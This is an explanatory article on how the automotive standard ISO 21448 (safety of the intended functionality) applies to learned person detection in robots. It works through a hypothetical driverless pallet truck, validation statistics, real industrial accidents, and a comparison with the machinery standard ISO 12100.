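# Safety of the intended functionality (ISO 21448) applied to learned robot perception

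## What is safety of the intended functionality?

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the branch of safety engineering that deals with harm caused by machines working as designed. The term comes from the car industry. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 defines it as "absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards resulting from functional insufficiencies" (ISO, 2022). A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification, or a limit of technical performance, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when some condition in the surroundings triggers it. Robots that use trained models to detect people in factories, warehouses, homes and fields have the same kind of weakness, and their makers have to decide how much of the car industry's method applies to their robots.

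A hypothetical warehouse runs 40 driverless pallet trucks, each for 5,000 hours a year (all figures for this fleet are illustrative). Each truck uses two sensors to stop for people. A certified laser scanner sweeps one horizontal plane near the floor, and a camera feeds a learned detector, a program whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules, which marks the people in each image. A worker crouches on an empty pallet at the edge of an aisle and leans out to pick up a dropped label. His feet are outside the truck's path, and his head and chest are above the scanner's plane, so the scanner correctly registers clear floor. He is in full view of the camera, but the detector was trained mostly on images of people standing and walking, and it does not mark him. The truck drives into him. A technician who takes the truck apart afterwards finds nothing broken. The laser, camera,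 computer and brakes all meet their specifications, and the software runs as written.

### Faults and insufficiencies

Suppose instead that moisture had got into a connector and cut the camera's signal, or that a programmer had reversed a comparison so that the truck braked only for distant people. Those are faults, which an older standard, ISO 26262, addresses in road vehicles. It covers random hardware failures as well as systematic failures, which come from development mistakes and recur in every unit.

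ISO 26262 leaves out the crouching worker because of how its definitions build on one another, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) sets out. The standard defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, and malfunctioning behaviour as a failure, or unintended behaviour with respect to the design intent. The truck's designers intended it to brake when the scanner registers an object or the detector marks a person. Neither happened, so the truck behaved as intended. Under these definitions there was no malfunctioning behaviour and therefore no hazard, although the worker was hurt.

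Koopman and Widen call this an implicit assumption that a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. ISO acknowledges the assumption in the introduction to ISO 21448. It is reasonable for much of a car, because engineers can specify fairly completely what a part such as an airbag must do and have trusted methods for testing it. For this reason, ISO does not intend the standard for airbags or stability control. The assumption fails when a machine has to perceive its surroundings through sensors, because nobody can fully specify what a person looks like to a camera. The causes ISO lists include an inability to perceive the environment correctly, a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input, and decisions that people do not expect. ISO considers these especially relevant to machine learning.

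A component can therefore look harmless in an analysis of faults and still matter a good deal for safety. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) works through an example of hands-off motorway driving, in which perception software decides whether the road is suitable for the driver to let go of the wheel. The team, engineers at the chip company Qualcomm, considered what would happen if the function switched itself on when it should not. The ISO 26262 analysis put the function in the lowest class, which requires only ordinary quality management, because the driver stays responsible for the car. The SOTIF analysis found a hazard that could cause severe injury, and the team traced one possible cause to a flaw in what the model had learned. The example was worked out on paper, and the team assumed that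 the remaining risk exceeds the limit. It shows that the two analyses can reach different conclusions, but not how often they do.

### From triggering condition to harm

ISO describes such accidents as a chain of causes and effects that begins with a *triggering condition*, a specific condition of a scenario that initiates the machine's reaction. For the truck, this is the worker's posture and position. Triggering conditions can be ordinary, and several can build up gradually, as when low sun moves slowly across a camera's view.

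The triggering condition activates the *functional insufficiency*. The detector's weakness with crouching people was present on every shift, but it was harmless as long as nobody crouched in front of a truck. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes. The circumstances that led to the mistake are the triggering condition, and the poor accuracy of the perception is the insufficiency. The distinction is useful because a warehouse can address either one, by clearing pallets from the edges of aisles or by having the detector retrained.

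When the insufficiency is in one component, its immediate result is an *output insufficiency*. The detector passes on an empty list of people when the list should have one entry. This does not always lead to hazardous behaviour. If the worker had been standing in the aisle, the scanner would have detected his legs and the truck would have stopped. ISO calls such a weakness a multiple-point functional insufficiency because it leads to hazardous behaviour only in combination with an insufficiency in another element, here the scanner's inability to detect anything above its plane. On a truck that relied on the camera alone, the same weakness in the detector would be a single-point functional insufficiency.

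*Hazardous behaviour* is what the whole machine does wrong, such as the truck failing to stop for a person. It creates the *hazard*, the potential source of harm, which here is a heavy vehicle that keeps moving towards whoever is in front of it. The hazard becomes a hazardous event only when someone is within reach, and *harm*, meaning physical injury, follows only if nobody brings the event under control in time. The worker might hear the truck and pull back, or a colleague might press the emergency stop. In a car with driver assistance, the driver is usually the one who must prevent harm at this stage. The pallet truck has no driver, so this task falls largely to the person in its path.

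A supervisor who sends the truck into a yard that its maker ruled out commits what ISO calls direct misuse, which can act as a triggering condition. A worker who rides on the load commits indirect misuse, which does not change how the truck behaves but makes an accident more severe or harder to control.

### Gaps in the specification and limits of performance

The truck's detector could have been weak for different reasons. The written requirements may have covered only standing and walking people, in which case the developers gathered pictures to match and the detector meets every requirement. ISO calls this an insufficiency of specification, and gives the example of an uncommon road sign that nobody included. Or the requirements may have covered crouching people, and the developers trained for them, but the detector still misses some in poor light. That is a performance insufficiency, a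 limitation of technical capability like a sensor's limited range. Fixing a gap in the specification takes a new requirement and probably new training pictures, while a performance limit may call for a better camera or a lower speed.

Insufficiencies of specification and insufficiencies of performance are hard to tell apart in a learned detector, because the training images partly replace a written specification. A shortage of crouching people in those images could count as either kind. Both kinds can also remain unknown for a long time. An *unknown hazardous scenario* is a situation that would lead to hazardous behaviour and that the developer has not yet identified. Koopman and Widen point out that the ISO 21448 method assumes developers can make their specifications complete enough before deployment. This is a strong assumption for machines in open surroundings.

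### Two deaths

The cause of a real accident is seldom as clear as in the invented one. In November 2023 an industrial robot at a produce-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, pressed a man against a conveyor belt and killed him. He worked for a robotics company and had come to inspect the machine. Early reports drew on the Yonhap news agency, and Dawn's *Industrial robot kills one in South Korea* (2023) said the robot appeared to have malfunctioned and identified the man as a box. The police account soon changed. Kim's Associated Press report, *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, quoted an unnamed police official who denied that the robot had confused a human with a box. The official said that the robot's sensors were designed to identify boxes, and that security video showed the man moving near it with a box in his hands, which probably triggered it. Police thought human error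 more likely than a problem with the machine, but they were still investigating whether it was defective or badly designed. The reports therefore establish neither a perception failure nor the absence of a fault. If the official was right and nothing had broken, the accident would look more like a gap in the specification, which had the robot react to boxes but made no provision for a person holding one.

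A death in Washington State in December 2015 fits the pallet truck better. The Washington State FACE Program's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) describes a driverless forklift at a bottled-water plant. The forklift stopped when its safety sensors detected an obstacle and resumed work as soon as the obstacle was gone, unless someone had pressed the emergency stop. Strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets, stuck to the forks and set off the alarm. Investigators believe that a dock coordinator did not press the emergency stop, which the manual required, before he bent or knelt under the raised forks, outside the sensors' field, to pull a strip away. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift started again and the forks came down on him.

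In ISO's vocabulary, a detection field that leaves out the space under the forks looks like a performance limitation, and the rule that a clear field is enough to restart looks like a gap in the specification. Skipping the emergency stop would be misuse, but foreseeable given how often the alarms went off. The investigators did not describe it this way, and they recommended training and spot checks. Their narrative mentions no broken part but does not rule one out, and it is marked as based on preliminary data and not a final determination of the cause. Koopman and Widen describe a similar case on the road, in which a robotaxi struck a pedestrian and stopped, then lost track of the person and pulled over, dragging the pedestrian underneath.

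The number of deaths that follow this pattern is hard to determine. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) noted that the United States had no standard codes for robot-related injuries and that its injury data lacked detail on how they happened.

### What the standard covers

ISO 21448 applies only to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, so it does not cover forklifts. Within those vehicles, it covers functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings from complex sensors and algorithms, from emergency braking to full self-driving. It gives an order of work for these functions, organised around four areas of scenarios. The standard includes foreseeable misuse and remote operation, but excludes faults covered by ISO 26262, cybersecurity threats, deliberate abuse of the function, and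 harm that comes directly from the technology, such as eye damage from a lidar beam.

The line between functional insufficiencies and faults is partly a matter of convention. ISO 21448 acknowledges this: "One could interpret the functional insufficiencies addressed in this document as systematic faults." For example, a training set without crouching people is a development mistake that affects every truck in the series. The standard replies that insufficiencies need their own measures, which complement those of ISO 26262. This is convincing for gaps in the specification, because checking a program against its specification cannot reveal what the specification omits. The case is less clear for performance limits. If the requirements demand that the detector find crouching people and it does not, that sounds like unintended behaviour in the old sense. ISO 21448 avoids this by defining intended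 behaviour as what the developer considers nominal, given the technology's inherent limitations. Under this definition, a detector that misses a few people because detectors of its kind do so is still behaving as intended.

The definition of SOTIF depends on what counts as "unreasonable" risk. ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm, and unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable by society's valid moral concepts. This sets no numerical limit, so the developer has to state an *acceptance criterion*, in figures or in words. For the pallet trucks, it might be at most one collision with a person in ten years of fleet operation. The fleet works 200,000 hours a year, so this comes to one collision in 2 million hours, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. A *validation target* is the test result that the developer takes as showing that the criterion is met, such as a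 certain number of hours without hazardous behaviour. Both apply within the *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions under which the maker specifies that the machine will work. The *residual risk* is the risk left after all protective measures.

### The vocabulary of machinery safety

Machinery standards cover pallet trucks and industrial robots. The general one is ISO 12100, on risk assessment. These standards use different terms. A *safety function*, such as stopping for a person, is one whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. A *demand* is an occasion when that function has to act, such as when someone steps into the truck's path.

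ISO 13849 grades the reliability of a safety function by *performance level* (PL), from a, the lowest, to e. IDEC, which makes safety components, quotes the definition of PL as a level that specifies the ability of the safety-related parts of a control system to perform a safety function "under foreseeable conditions". Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* lists the range of dangerous failures per hour for each level. The last column below shows these ranges multiplied by the fleet's 200,000 hours.

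| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Dangerous failures per year in the fleet (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 2 to 20 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 0.6 to 2 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 to 0.2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 0.002 to 0.02 |

Older texts call the hourly figure a probability. The 2023 edition of the standard renamed it the average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour (PFH). According to DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, the new name changes nothing technically.

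At PL d, the whole fleet would have one dangerous failure of the stopping function every 5 to 50 years. Such a failure can lead to a collision only if a demand arrives while the function is out of action. The acceptance criterion of 5 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour falls inside the band for PL d, but a PL d stopping function does not necessarily meet it, because the band counts only dangerous failures of the control system. The truck that hit the crouching worker had no such failure. If the scanner and the detector together missed a crouching person every month with every part intact, the PFH would not change. This holds even if one argues that a crouching worker is a "foreseeable condition" in any warehouse and that the definition of the performance level therefore covers him.

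## What steps does ISO 21448 prescribe?

A developer who follows ISO 21448 sorts the situations a machine may meet into four areas and works in order through nine clauses, the numbered chapters that contain the standard's requirements. Both the areas and the clauses concern *scenarios*, short sequences of events such as a worker stepping onto a pallet while a truck approaches.

### The four scenario areas

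A scenario's area depends on whether the developer has identified it and whether it leads to hazardous behaviour. For the pallet trucks, the areas might contain these scenarios (illustrative):

| | Known to the maker | Unknown to the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | A worker walks across the aisle and the truck stops. | A visitor crosses the aisle on crutches. Nobody has considered this, but the truck would stop. |
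| Hazardous | A worker crouches on a pallet and leans into the truck's path. | A technician leans head first out of the lowest shelf of a rack. Nobody has considered this, and the truck would not stop. |

Analysis, testing and accidents turn unknown scenarios into known ones. A change to the truck or its operating conditions can then make a hazardous scenario non-hazardous. Scenarios can also become hazardous, for example if a retrained detector gets worse at something it used to do well, or if the warehouse dims its lights to save power.

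According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), the developer modifies the function to lower the risk from known hazardous scenarios and uses a test strategy to show that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. Neither group of scenarios has to be eliminated. For example, a learned detector might miss a crouching worker in one encounter out of fifty. Retraining would lower that fraction but probably not to zero, so the scenario would remain hazardous, with a smaller risk.

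### The nine clauses

Clauses 1 to 4 are introductory. The table gives the inputs and results of the other nine, as summarized in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025).

| Clause | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Specification and design | Intended use, lessons from earlier rounds | Description of the function, its ODD and its design |
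| 6. Hazards | The specification | Hazardous behaviours to deal with, and acceptance criteria |
| 7. Insufficiencies and triggering conditions | The specification and the hazards | A list of weaknesses and triggers, and a judgement on whether the risk can be acceptable |
| 8. Functional modification | Risks judged unacceptable | Changes that go back into the specification |
| 9. Test strategy | Acceptance criteria | Test methods and validation targets |
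| 10. Known scenarios | Known hazardous scenarios, validation targets | Test results and the residual risk from these scenarios |
| 11. Unknown scenarios | Validation targets, methods of exploration | An estimate of the remaining unknown risk, and newly found scenarios |
| 12. Release | All earlier results | A safety argument and a recommendation on release |
| 13. Operation | Reports from the field | Newly found problems, which restart the process |

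In the sequence from Clause 5 to Clause 13, Clause 8 can be skipped or repeated. It applies only when the risk is too high, and *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on analysing the errors of automated driving systems, describes returning to it whenever a later step shows that the risk does not meet the acceptance criteria.

### From specification to triggering condition

If the pallet truck's maker had followed these clauses before selling any trucks, it would have written down under Clause 5 where the trucks would work, how fast they would travel and how they would stop for people. The description would have included known limits, such as the height of the scanner's plane.

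Under Clause 6, the maker identifies hazardous behaviours of the whole truck, such as failing to stop for a person in its path. The maker may set a behaviour aside only if each resulting hazard is either controllable in general or harmless. The maker cannot set this failure aside, because a moving truck can cause severe injury and a crouching worker cannot reliably get out of its way.

The screening is simpler than in ISO 26262, which grades severity, controllability and exposure (how often people are in a situation where the hazard could hurt them). Clause 6 reduces severity and controllability to yes or no and leaves out exposure. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, call this a possible regression and find no rationale for it in the standard. Leaving out exposure is at least cautious, since the maker cannot dismiss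 crouching workers merely because they are rare. The yes-or-no test for controllability is more troubling, because a hazard can count as "controllable in general" even if a few people would fail to escape it.

The maker also needs an acceptance criterion. An annex to the standard derives one for emergency braking in cars by dividing the distance all vehicles travel in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. A warehouse could do the same with the operating hours of human-driven forklifts. If these forklifts had worked 20 million hours at comparable sites and hit ten people, the benchmark would be one collision in 2 million hours, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the criterion already set for the trucks (all figures illustrative). A safety factor would make the criterion stricter.

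Under Clause 7, the maker searches systematically for weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, using expert judgement and possibly field experience. The engineers notice that neither sensor reliably detects a crouching person. They estimate that a truck will fail to stop for such a person once in 100,000 hours, and that one failure in five will end in a collision. This comes to 2 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour, four times the acceptance criterion.

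A lower figure might still not have been enough, because Clause 7, as quoted by Putze and colleagues, also requires that there be "no known scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users". In a warehouse, this requirement would protect the few people who relabel pallets all day, whose higher risk an average over the whole workforce would hide.

### Responses to an unacceptable risk

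ISO lists four kinds of measure in Clause 8:

- **System modification.** The maker improves the sensing, for example with another scanner at chest height or a detector trained on crouching people.
- **Functional restriction.** The truck slows to walking pace beside pallets, or stays out of an aisle while people are working there.
- **Handing over authority.** The system passes control to a person.
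- **Measures against foreseeable misuse.** The truck refuses to move when someone is riding on the load.

At lower levels of automation, a driver or "fallback-ready user" takes over when a car's system reaches its limits. At the two highest levels, the system must manage without a person taking over, and so must the driverless pallet truck. A remote operator could help a truck that has stopped and cannot find a way round an obstacle, but would probably be too slow to save the crouching worker. The truck would also have to detect that it needed help, and a detector that reports an empty aisle would not trigger a request. Measures that keep a driver attentive do not apply either, although the maker still has to consider misuse by supervisors and other workers.

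The last step is for the robot to enter a *minimal risk condition*, a state that reduces the risk when it cannot complete its trip. For a pallet truck this usually means stopping, which is much easier in an aisle than on a motorway. Stopping is not always harmless, though. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis that stopped and got in the way of emergency crews. San Francisco's responders reported at least 55 incidents of robotaxi interference, none of which definitively led to injury. A pallet truck that stops across a fire exit would create the same kind of problem.

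The maker adds the higher scanner, retrains the detector, updates the specification and repeats the analysis. The new estimate is one failure to stop in a million hours. With one in five of these failures ending in a collision, the estimated collision rate is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, below the criterion. The remaining clauses deal with testing these estimates.

### From acceptance criterion to validation target

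Under Clause 9, the maker chooses methods for testing whether the truck meets the acceptance criterion and turns the criterion into validation targets with a clear pass or fail. The tests must cover the relevant scenarios sufficiently, and the maker has to justify the amount of testing.

The standard's annex gives a worked method for a numerical criterion, which Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct as a statistical test. The test starts from the assumption that the truck is worse than acceptable. The maker then looks for a test long enough that such a truck would be unlikely to get through without a single event. If events are independent and occur at a constant average rate *R*, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−RT). Setting this to 5%, for 95% confidence, gives

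T = −ln(0.05) / R ≈ 3 / R

With *R* at 5 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour, the trucks would have to run for 6 million hours without a collision. The fleet of 40 would need 30 years.

The annex shortens the test by counting hazardous behaviour instead of harm. It treats the rate of harm as the rate of hazardous behaviour multiplied by three probabilities: that someone is exposed, that nobody controls the situation, and that the result is severe enough to count. For the trucks, exposure is certain because the hazardous behaviour is failing to stop for a person already in the path. One failure in five ends in a collision, and every collision is severe enough to count. The tolerable rate of failing to stop is therefore 5 × 10⁻⁷ / 0.2, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the target falls to 1.2 million hours, or six years for the fleet.

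Putze and colleagues find three errors in this calculation that go beyond simplification. The probabilities are not properly conditional on all the preceding events. The formula handles only one hazardous behaviour, but several can lead to the same harm, and their contributions have to be added. It also treats probabilities taken from field data as independent of the machine. For example, the one-in-five figure might come from older, noisier trucks, and fewer people would jump clear of a quiet one.

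The test can also fail trucks that meet the limit. If the maker's estimate of one failure to stop in a million hours is right, the fleet is well within the limit but has only about a 30% chance of completing 1.2 million hours without an event, and a single event means the truck fails. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the maker cannot simply extend the test, because this would raise the chance of passing an unsafe system.

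For known scenarios, the annex further separates how often the triggering condition occurs from how often the machine then fails. Suppose observation shows that someone crouches in a truck's path at most once in 1,000 truck-hours. The truck may then fail in at most one in 400 such encounters, and about 1,200 staged encounters without a failure would demonstrate this with 95% confidence. If the observation also has 95% confidence, the combined result has at least 90%. This calculation assigns the whole risk allowance to crouching people, but in practice each kind of scenario would get a share. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend separate validation targets for each class of scenario.

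The developer cannot simply multiply the frequency of triggers by the frequency of people's presence because, as Reichenbächer and colleagues note, the calculation has to account for statistical dependence between the two. In the warehouse, labels may fall off just where trucks set down pallets, so crouching workers and trucks would meet more often than if the two were independent.

The standard also uses the term "performance targets" for individual parts such as a detector, but does not define it. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on learned object detection with lidar, found that none of the earlier studies it discusses examined whether a target met under one condition is also met under another. A detector that passes 1,200 encounters in a bright test hall may still fail in a dim aisle.

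### Testing, release and operation

Clause 10 covers the known scenarios. The maker tests the sensing, the planning software and the brakes separately, and then the complete truck. These tests include the staged encounters with crouching dummies at different distances and in different light.

Clause 11 covers scenarios that nobody has thought of. To find them, the maker can vary the conditions of a simulation systematically or at random, or run trucks for a long period in a working warehouse. If a supervisor in such a trial sees a truck fail to slow for a technician leaning out of a rack, the scenario is now known to be hazardous, and the maker goes back to Clause 8. To complete Clause 11, the maker also has to demonstrate with sufficient confidence that the risk from scenarios still undiscovered meets the acceptance criteria.

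Under Clause 12, the maker reviews the results and argues that the residual risk is acceptable, as the basis for a recommendation on release. The maker must also have defined a process for monitoring the trucks in use, which Clause 13 covers. If a warehouse later changes its lighting or reports a near miss with somebody sitting on the floor, the maker reconsiders the risk.

### From the 2019 specification to the next edition

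Work on the standard began in 2016. The first version, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), was a 54-page specification for driver assistance, in which a human driver could still step in. The full standard, published in June 2022, extended the scope to all levels of driving automation, reworked the definitions and added Clause 13 on operation.

The standard has since gained some legal weight for road vehicles. Putze and colleagues report that a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires safety auditors to be competent in ISO 21448, and that German rules accept compliance with it as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment. This recognition does not extend to pallet trucks, whose makers would be using the method voluntarily.

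A second edition of ISO 21448 is at an early stage. The revision began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN. Study of a working draft began on 3 July 2026, according to ISO's project entry for *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. The published scope has not changed, so there is no sign yet of an extension to industrial robots.

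### Criticisms and replies

In the standard's diagram of the four areas, the size of the unknown hazardous region represents the number of scenarios, not their risk, as Reichenbächer and colleagues point out. One common scenario, such as picking up a dropped label, can be more dangerous than a thousand rare ones, so a small remaining region can still carry a large risk. The region also can't be drawn to scale. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, notes that the standard gives neither the number of hazardous scenarios nor their probability, and instead suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk. The count itself is arbitrary, because a worker crouching to the left and a worker crouching to the right could be one scenario or two.

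Clause 11 does not require anyone to measure the region of undiscovered hazardous scenarios. A long test without hazardous behaviour puts an upper limit on the combined risk from all of them, however many there are, as long as the test resembles later use. For example, a trial run only on day shifts provides little evidence about the risk at night.

Koopman and Widen object that safety within a stated domain is inadequate when nobody is responsible for keeping the machine inside it. Traditional safety engineering often leaves this to a human operator, such as a pilot who avoids extreme weather. Without an operator, an autonomous machine has to do this itself. It may have to refuse a trip, and it needs a safe response when sudden changes in conditions force it out of its domain. They cite a series of collisions involving emergency vehicles and cars with driving automation, with at least 14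 crashes, 15 injuries and one death. The common theme was that the system did not enforce its operating limits or do enough to keep drivers attentive, and the eventual recall concerned no single reproducible defect.

ISO 21448 partly addresses the problem. The hazard analysis in Clause 6 extends beyond the ODD, and the developer has to consider foreseeable direct misuse, such as the supervisor sending a truck into the yard. The standard also provides for either the driver or the system to respond when a vehicle leaves its ODD, although its example relies on the driver. These provisions help less with a truck that meets low sun as it passes an open dock door on its normal route, since nobody has misused it. Koopman and Widen's objection is therefore strongest for machines like the pallet truck, whose maker would have to write ODD enforcement into the specification from the start.

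Putze and colleagues also point out that ISO 21448 defines a hazard by reference to hazardous behaviour but never defines hazardous behaviour, and that any definition pieced together from its diagrams would be circular. They propose an easy fix, which is to define a hazard as a potential source of harm and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard. A more serious weakness is that the binding requirements appear only in the short statement of objectives at the head of each clause, and nothing in Clauses 6, 7 or 9 requires the developer to quantify risk. This freedom is useful to a robot maker with little accident data, but it lets two makers claim to have followed the same steps on very different evidence.

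### What research on the standard has covered

The research literature offers little help in comparing such claims. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) covers 51 papers from 2018 to 2023, selected from 1,014 search results. The papers address combining SOTIF with functional safety, handling uncertainty, identifying hazards, setting requirements for learned perception and analysing scenarios. The review found no unified criteria for judging whether a safety measure works, and too little attention to human behaviour.

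Many of the methods had limited testing. Some relied on a single use case, and others on simulation or on accident data from Germany alone. One group proposed a system that monitors whether a vehicle is still within its ODD, which is close to what Koopman and Widen ask for, but had not tested it in real-world conditions.

The review's search terms required papers to mention automated driving, so it cannot show how well the method works for other robots. Its findings on human behaviour are also mostly about drivers, but the people at risk from a pallet truck are those on foot nearby. Patel and colleagues do mention a later study, outside their main sample, that found gaps in ISO 21448 on how automated vehicles communicate with people outside them.

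## How do performance limits fit into a machine's risk assessment?

Under ISO 12100, the general machinery standard, a person detector is a safeguard that the designer adds to reduce a machine's risk. Its performance limits matter when the designer decides how much it has reduced that risk.

The current edition of ISO 12100 dates from 2010. In October 2025, ISO prepared a second draft of the next edition (ISO, 2025), which adds coverage of machine learning. ISO's members rejected the draft, but the core of the procedure is stable. According to *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, an article by the risk-assessment software maker IBF Solutions, the draft keeps the same flowchart for risk reduction as the 2010 edition.

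### The ISO 12100 procedure

The designer begins with the *limits of the machinery*. Use limits cover the intended use, foreseeable misuse and everyone who may come near the machine, from operators to visiting children. Space limits cover the machine's range of movement, and time limits cover the life of the machine and its parts. Other limits include whether the machine can work in wet weather or direct sunlight. The draft adds limits on any AI in the machine, such as the type of data used to train it. For the pallet truck, this entry might read "people standing and walking", and an attentive assessor would notice that it leaves out other postures.

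The second step is *hazard identification*. The designer looks for potential sources of harm in every task and every phase of the machine's life, when the machine works normally and when it malfunctions. In the draft, the causes of malfunction include failed components, software errors, damaged floors and "unintended self-evolving behaviour of applied artificial intelligence".

In the next step, *risk estimation*, the designer estimates the severity of the harm and its probability. The probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. The estimate can be in words, and ISO acknowledges that in many applications the data don't allow a numerical one. It also advises designers to put their effort into reducing risk rather than estimating it with absolute precision. An accident-free record does not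 count as proof of low risk.

In *risk evaluation*, the designer decides whether the risk needs further reduction. If it does, the designer works through three kinds of measure in a fixed order:

1. **Inherently safe design** removes the hazard or reduces the risk through the machine's own characteristics, such as a lower mass or speed.
2. **Safeguarding** adds guards and protective devices, including sensors that detect people.
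3. **Information for use** warns people about whatever risk remains.

The steps come in this order because experience shows that safeguards can fail or be bypassed and people may not follow instructions, whereas a machine designed to move slowly stays slow. After each step, the designer checks whether the risk is now low enough and whether the measure has created a new hazard.

### ISO 21448 in machinery terms

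Most of the ideas in ISO 21448 fit somewhere in this procedure, but some words mean different things in the two standards. The table uses the wording of the 2025 draft of ISO 12100.

| ISO 21448 | Nearest term in ISO 12100 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Limits of the machinery | Good. The limits also cover the machine's lifetime and the people around it. |
| Direct and indirect misuse | Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Good. ISO 12100 has one category. |
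| Hazard | Hazard | Partial. In ISO 12100 a moving truck is a hazard even when it behaves perfectly. |
| Hazardous behaviour | Hazardous machine behaviour | Good. One of the draft's examples is a failure to stop moving parts. |
| Hazardous event | Hazardous situation | Misleading. In ISO 12100 a "hazardous event" is any event that can cause harm. |
| Triggering condition | Surrounding conditions, external disturbances | Partial. Neither is limited to conditions that expose a weakness in an intact machine. |
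| Functional insufficiency | Design error or deficiency | Partial. ISO 12100 does not separate gaps in the specification from limits of performance. |
| Severity | Severity of harm | Good. ISO 12100 grades it, while Clause 6 of ISO 21448 reduces it to yes or no. |
| Exposure | Exposure of persons to the hazard | Partial. Clause 6 of ISO 21448 leaves it out, though it returns in the validation calculation. |
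| Controllability | Possibility of avoiding or limiting harm | Poor. A different person usually has to act. |
| Acceptance criterion | Tolerable risk | Partial. ISO 12100 does not make the designer write a criterion for each machine. |
| Functional modification | Three-step risk reduction | Good. ISO 12100 fixes the order. |
| Residual risk | Residual risk | Good. ISO 12100 separates the risk left by the designer from the risk left after the user's own measures. |
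| Validation target | None | The designer validates the control system against its specified performance. |
| Unknown hazardous scenario | None | The designer looks for "reasonably foreseeable" hazards. |
| Monitoring in operation | None | Accident history feeds into an assessment, but no clause covers collecting it after sale. |

The ISO 21448 terms with no counterpart in ISO 12100 all concern what the designer still does not know when the assessment is finished. ISO 12100 handles a hazard well once somebody has identified it, but it helps much less with a detector whose weaknesses nobody has listed yet.

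Of the terms that have a counterpart, controllability fits worst, because the pallet truck has no driver and escape is left to the person in its path. The designer weighs how suddenly the harm would come, whether the person knows about the danger, and how agile and experienced that person is. Experience may help less than expected, because a worker who has seen the trucks stop for him hundreds of times has little reason to step aside. A truck that has not detected him also won't slow down or sound a horn. The designer therefore has to estimate the chance of escape for someone the detector has missed, which is probably lower than for people in general. Putze and colleagues criticise the ISO 21448 annex for overlooking this kind of dependence.

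The people at risk also differ. Car makers have to protect a public that isn't trained in how their vehicles behave. Machine makers often sell to employers who can train their staff, and ISO 12100 allows the designer to take training into account. However, training cannot replace safer design or safeguarding where those are practicable, and the designer has to allow for the fact that rules people must follow are relatively unreliable. The pallet truck's maker therefore can't deal with the detector's weakness simply by telling workers not to crouch, and visitors and cleaners may never have heard the instruction.

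Another difference is that machines change hands before they reach their final form. An integrator, a company that builds robots into a working installation, might put the pallet trucks in a cold store where everyone wears bulky hooded coats, or fit a taller load carrier that blocks part of the camera's view. The maker's test results would then no longer apply to the truck in use. Under ISO 12100, the "designer" can be the manufacturer, the integrator, the supplier, or a user who makes a safety-relevant modification, so responsibility for the new assessment can move to the integrator. But the integrator probably has neither the training images nor the detector's detailed results. The draft's entry on training data would help if the maker included it in the handbook, but "images of warehouse workers" would be too vague to settle whether hooded coats are covered.

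Software updates also change the machine after sale. If a remote update can affect safety, the draft requires whoever carries it out to validate it and to revise the information for use to match. A retrained detector sent to all 40 trucks overnight would be such an update.

### A complete entry for the pallet truck

Suppose the maker writes the entry for aisle collisions twice, first in the usual way and then with an analysis of the detector's limits. All figures are illustrative.

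| | Usual entry | Entry with the detector's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Working on foot in an aisle | Crouching on a pallet and leaning out to pick up a label |
| Hazard | Moving truck that can crush a person | The same |
| Triggering condition | None recorded | Feet outside the path, head and chest above the scanner's plane, crouching posture |
| Reason the truck does not stop | A part of the stopping function fails | The scanner sweeps too low, and the detector learned from few images of crouching people |
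| Severity | Death | Death |
| Exposure | People in the aisles all day | One crouching person in the path per 1,000 truck-hours |
| Hazardous event | At PL d, less than one dangerous failure per million hours | One miss in 100 encounters, or one per 100,000 hours |
| Avoidance | A person on foot can step aside | Four people in five pull back in time |
| Protective measures | Stopping function at PL d, warning light | Lower top speed, second scanner at chest height, retrained detector, warning in the handbook |
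| Remaining risk | Tolerable, in the assessor's judgement | One collision in 10 million hours |

Before any new measures, the second version gives the same collision rate as the maker's ISO 21448 analysis:

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

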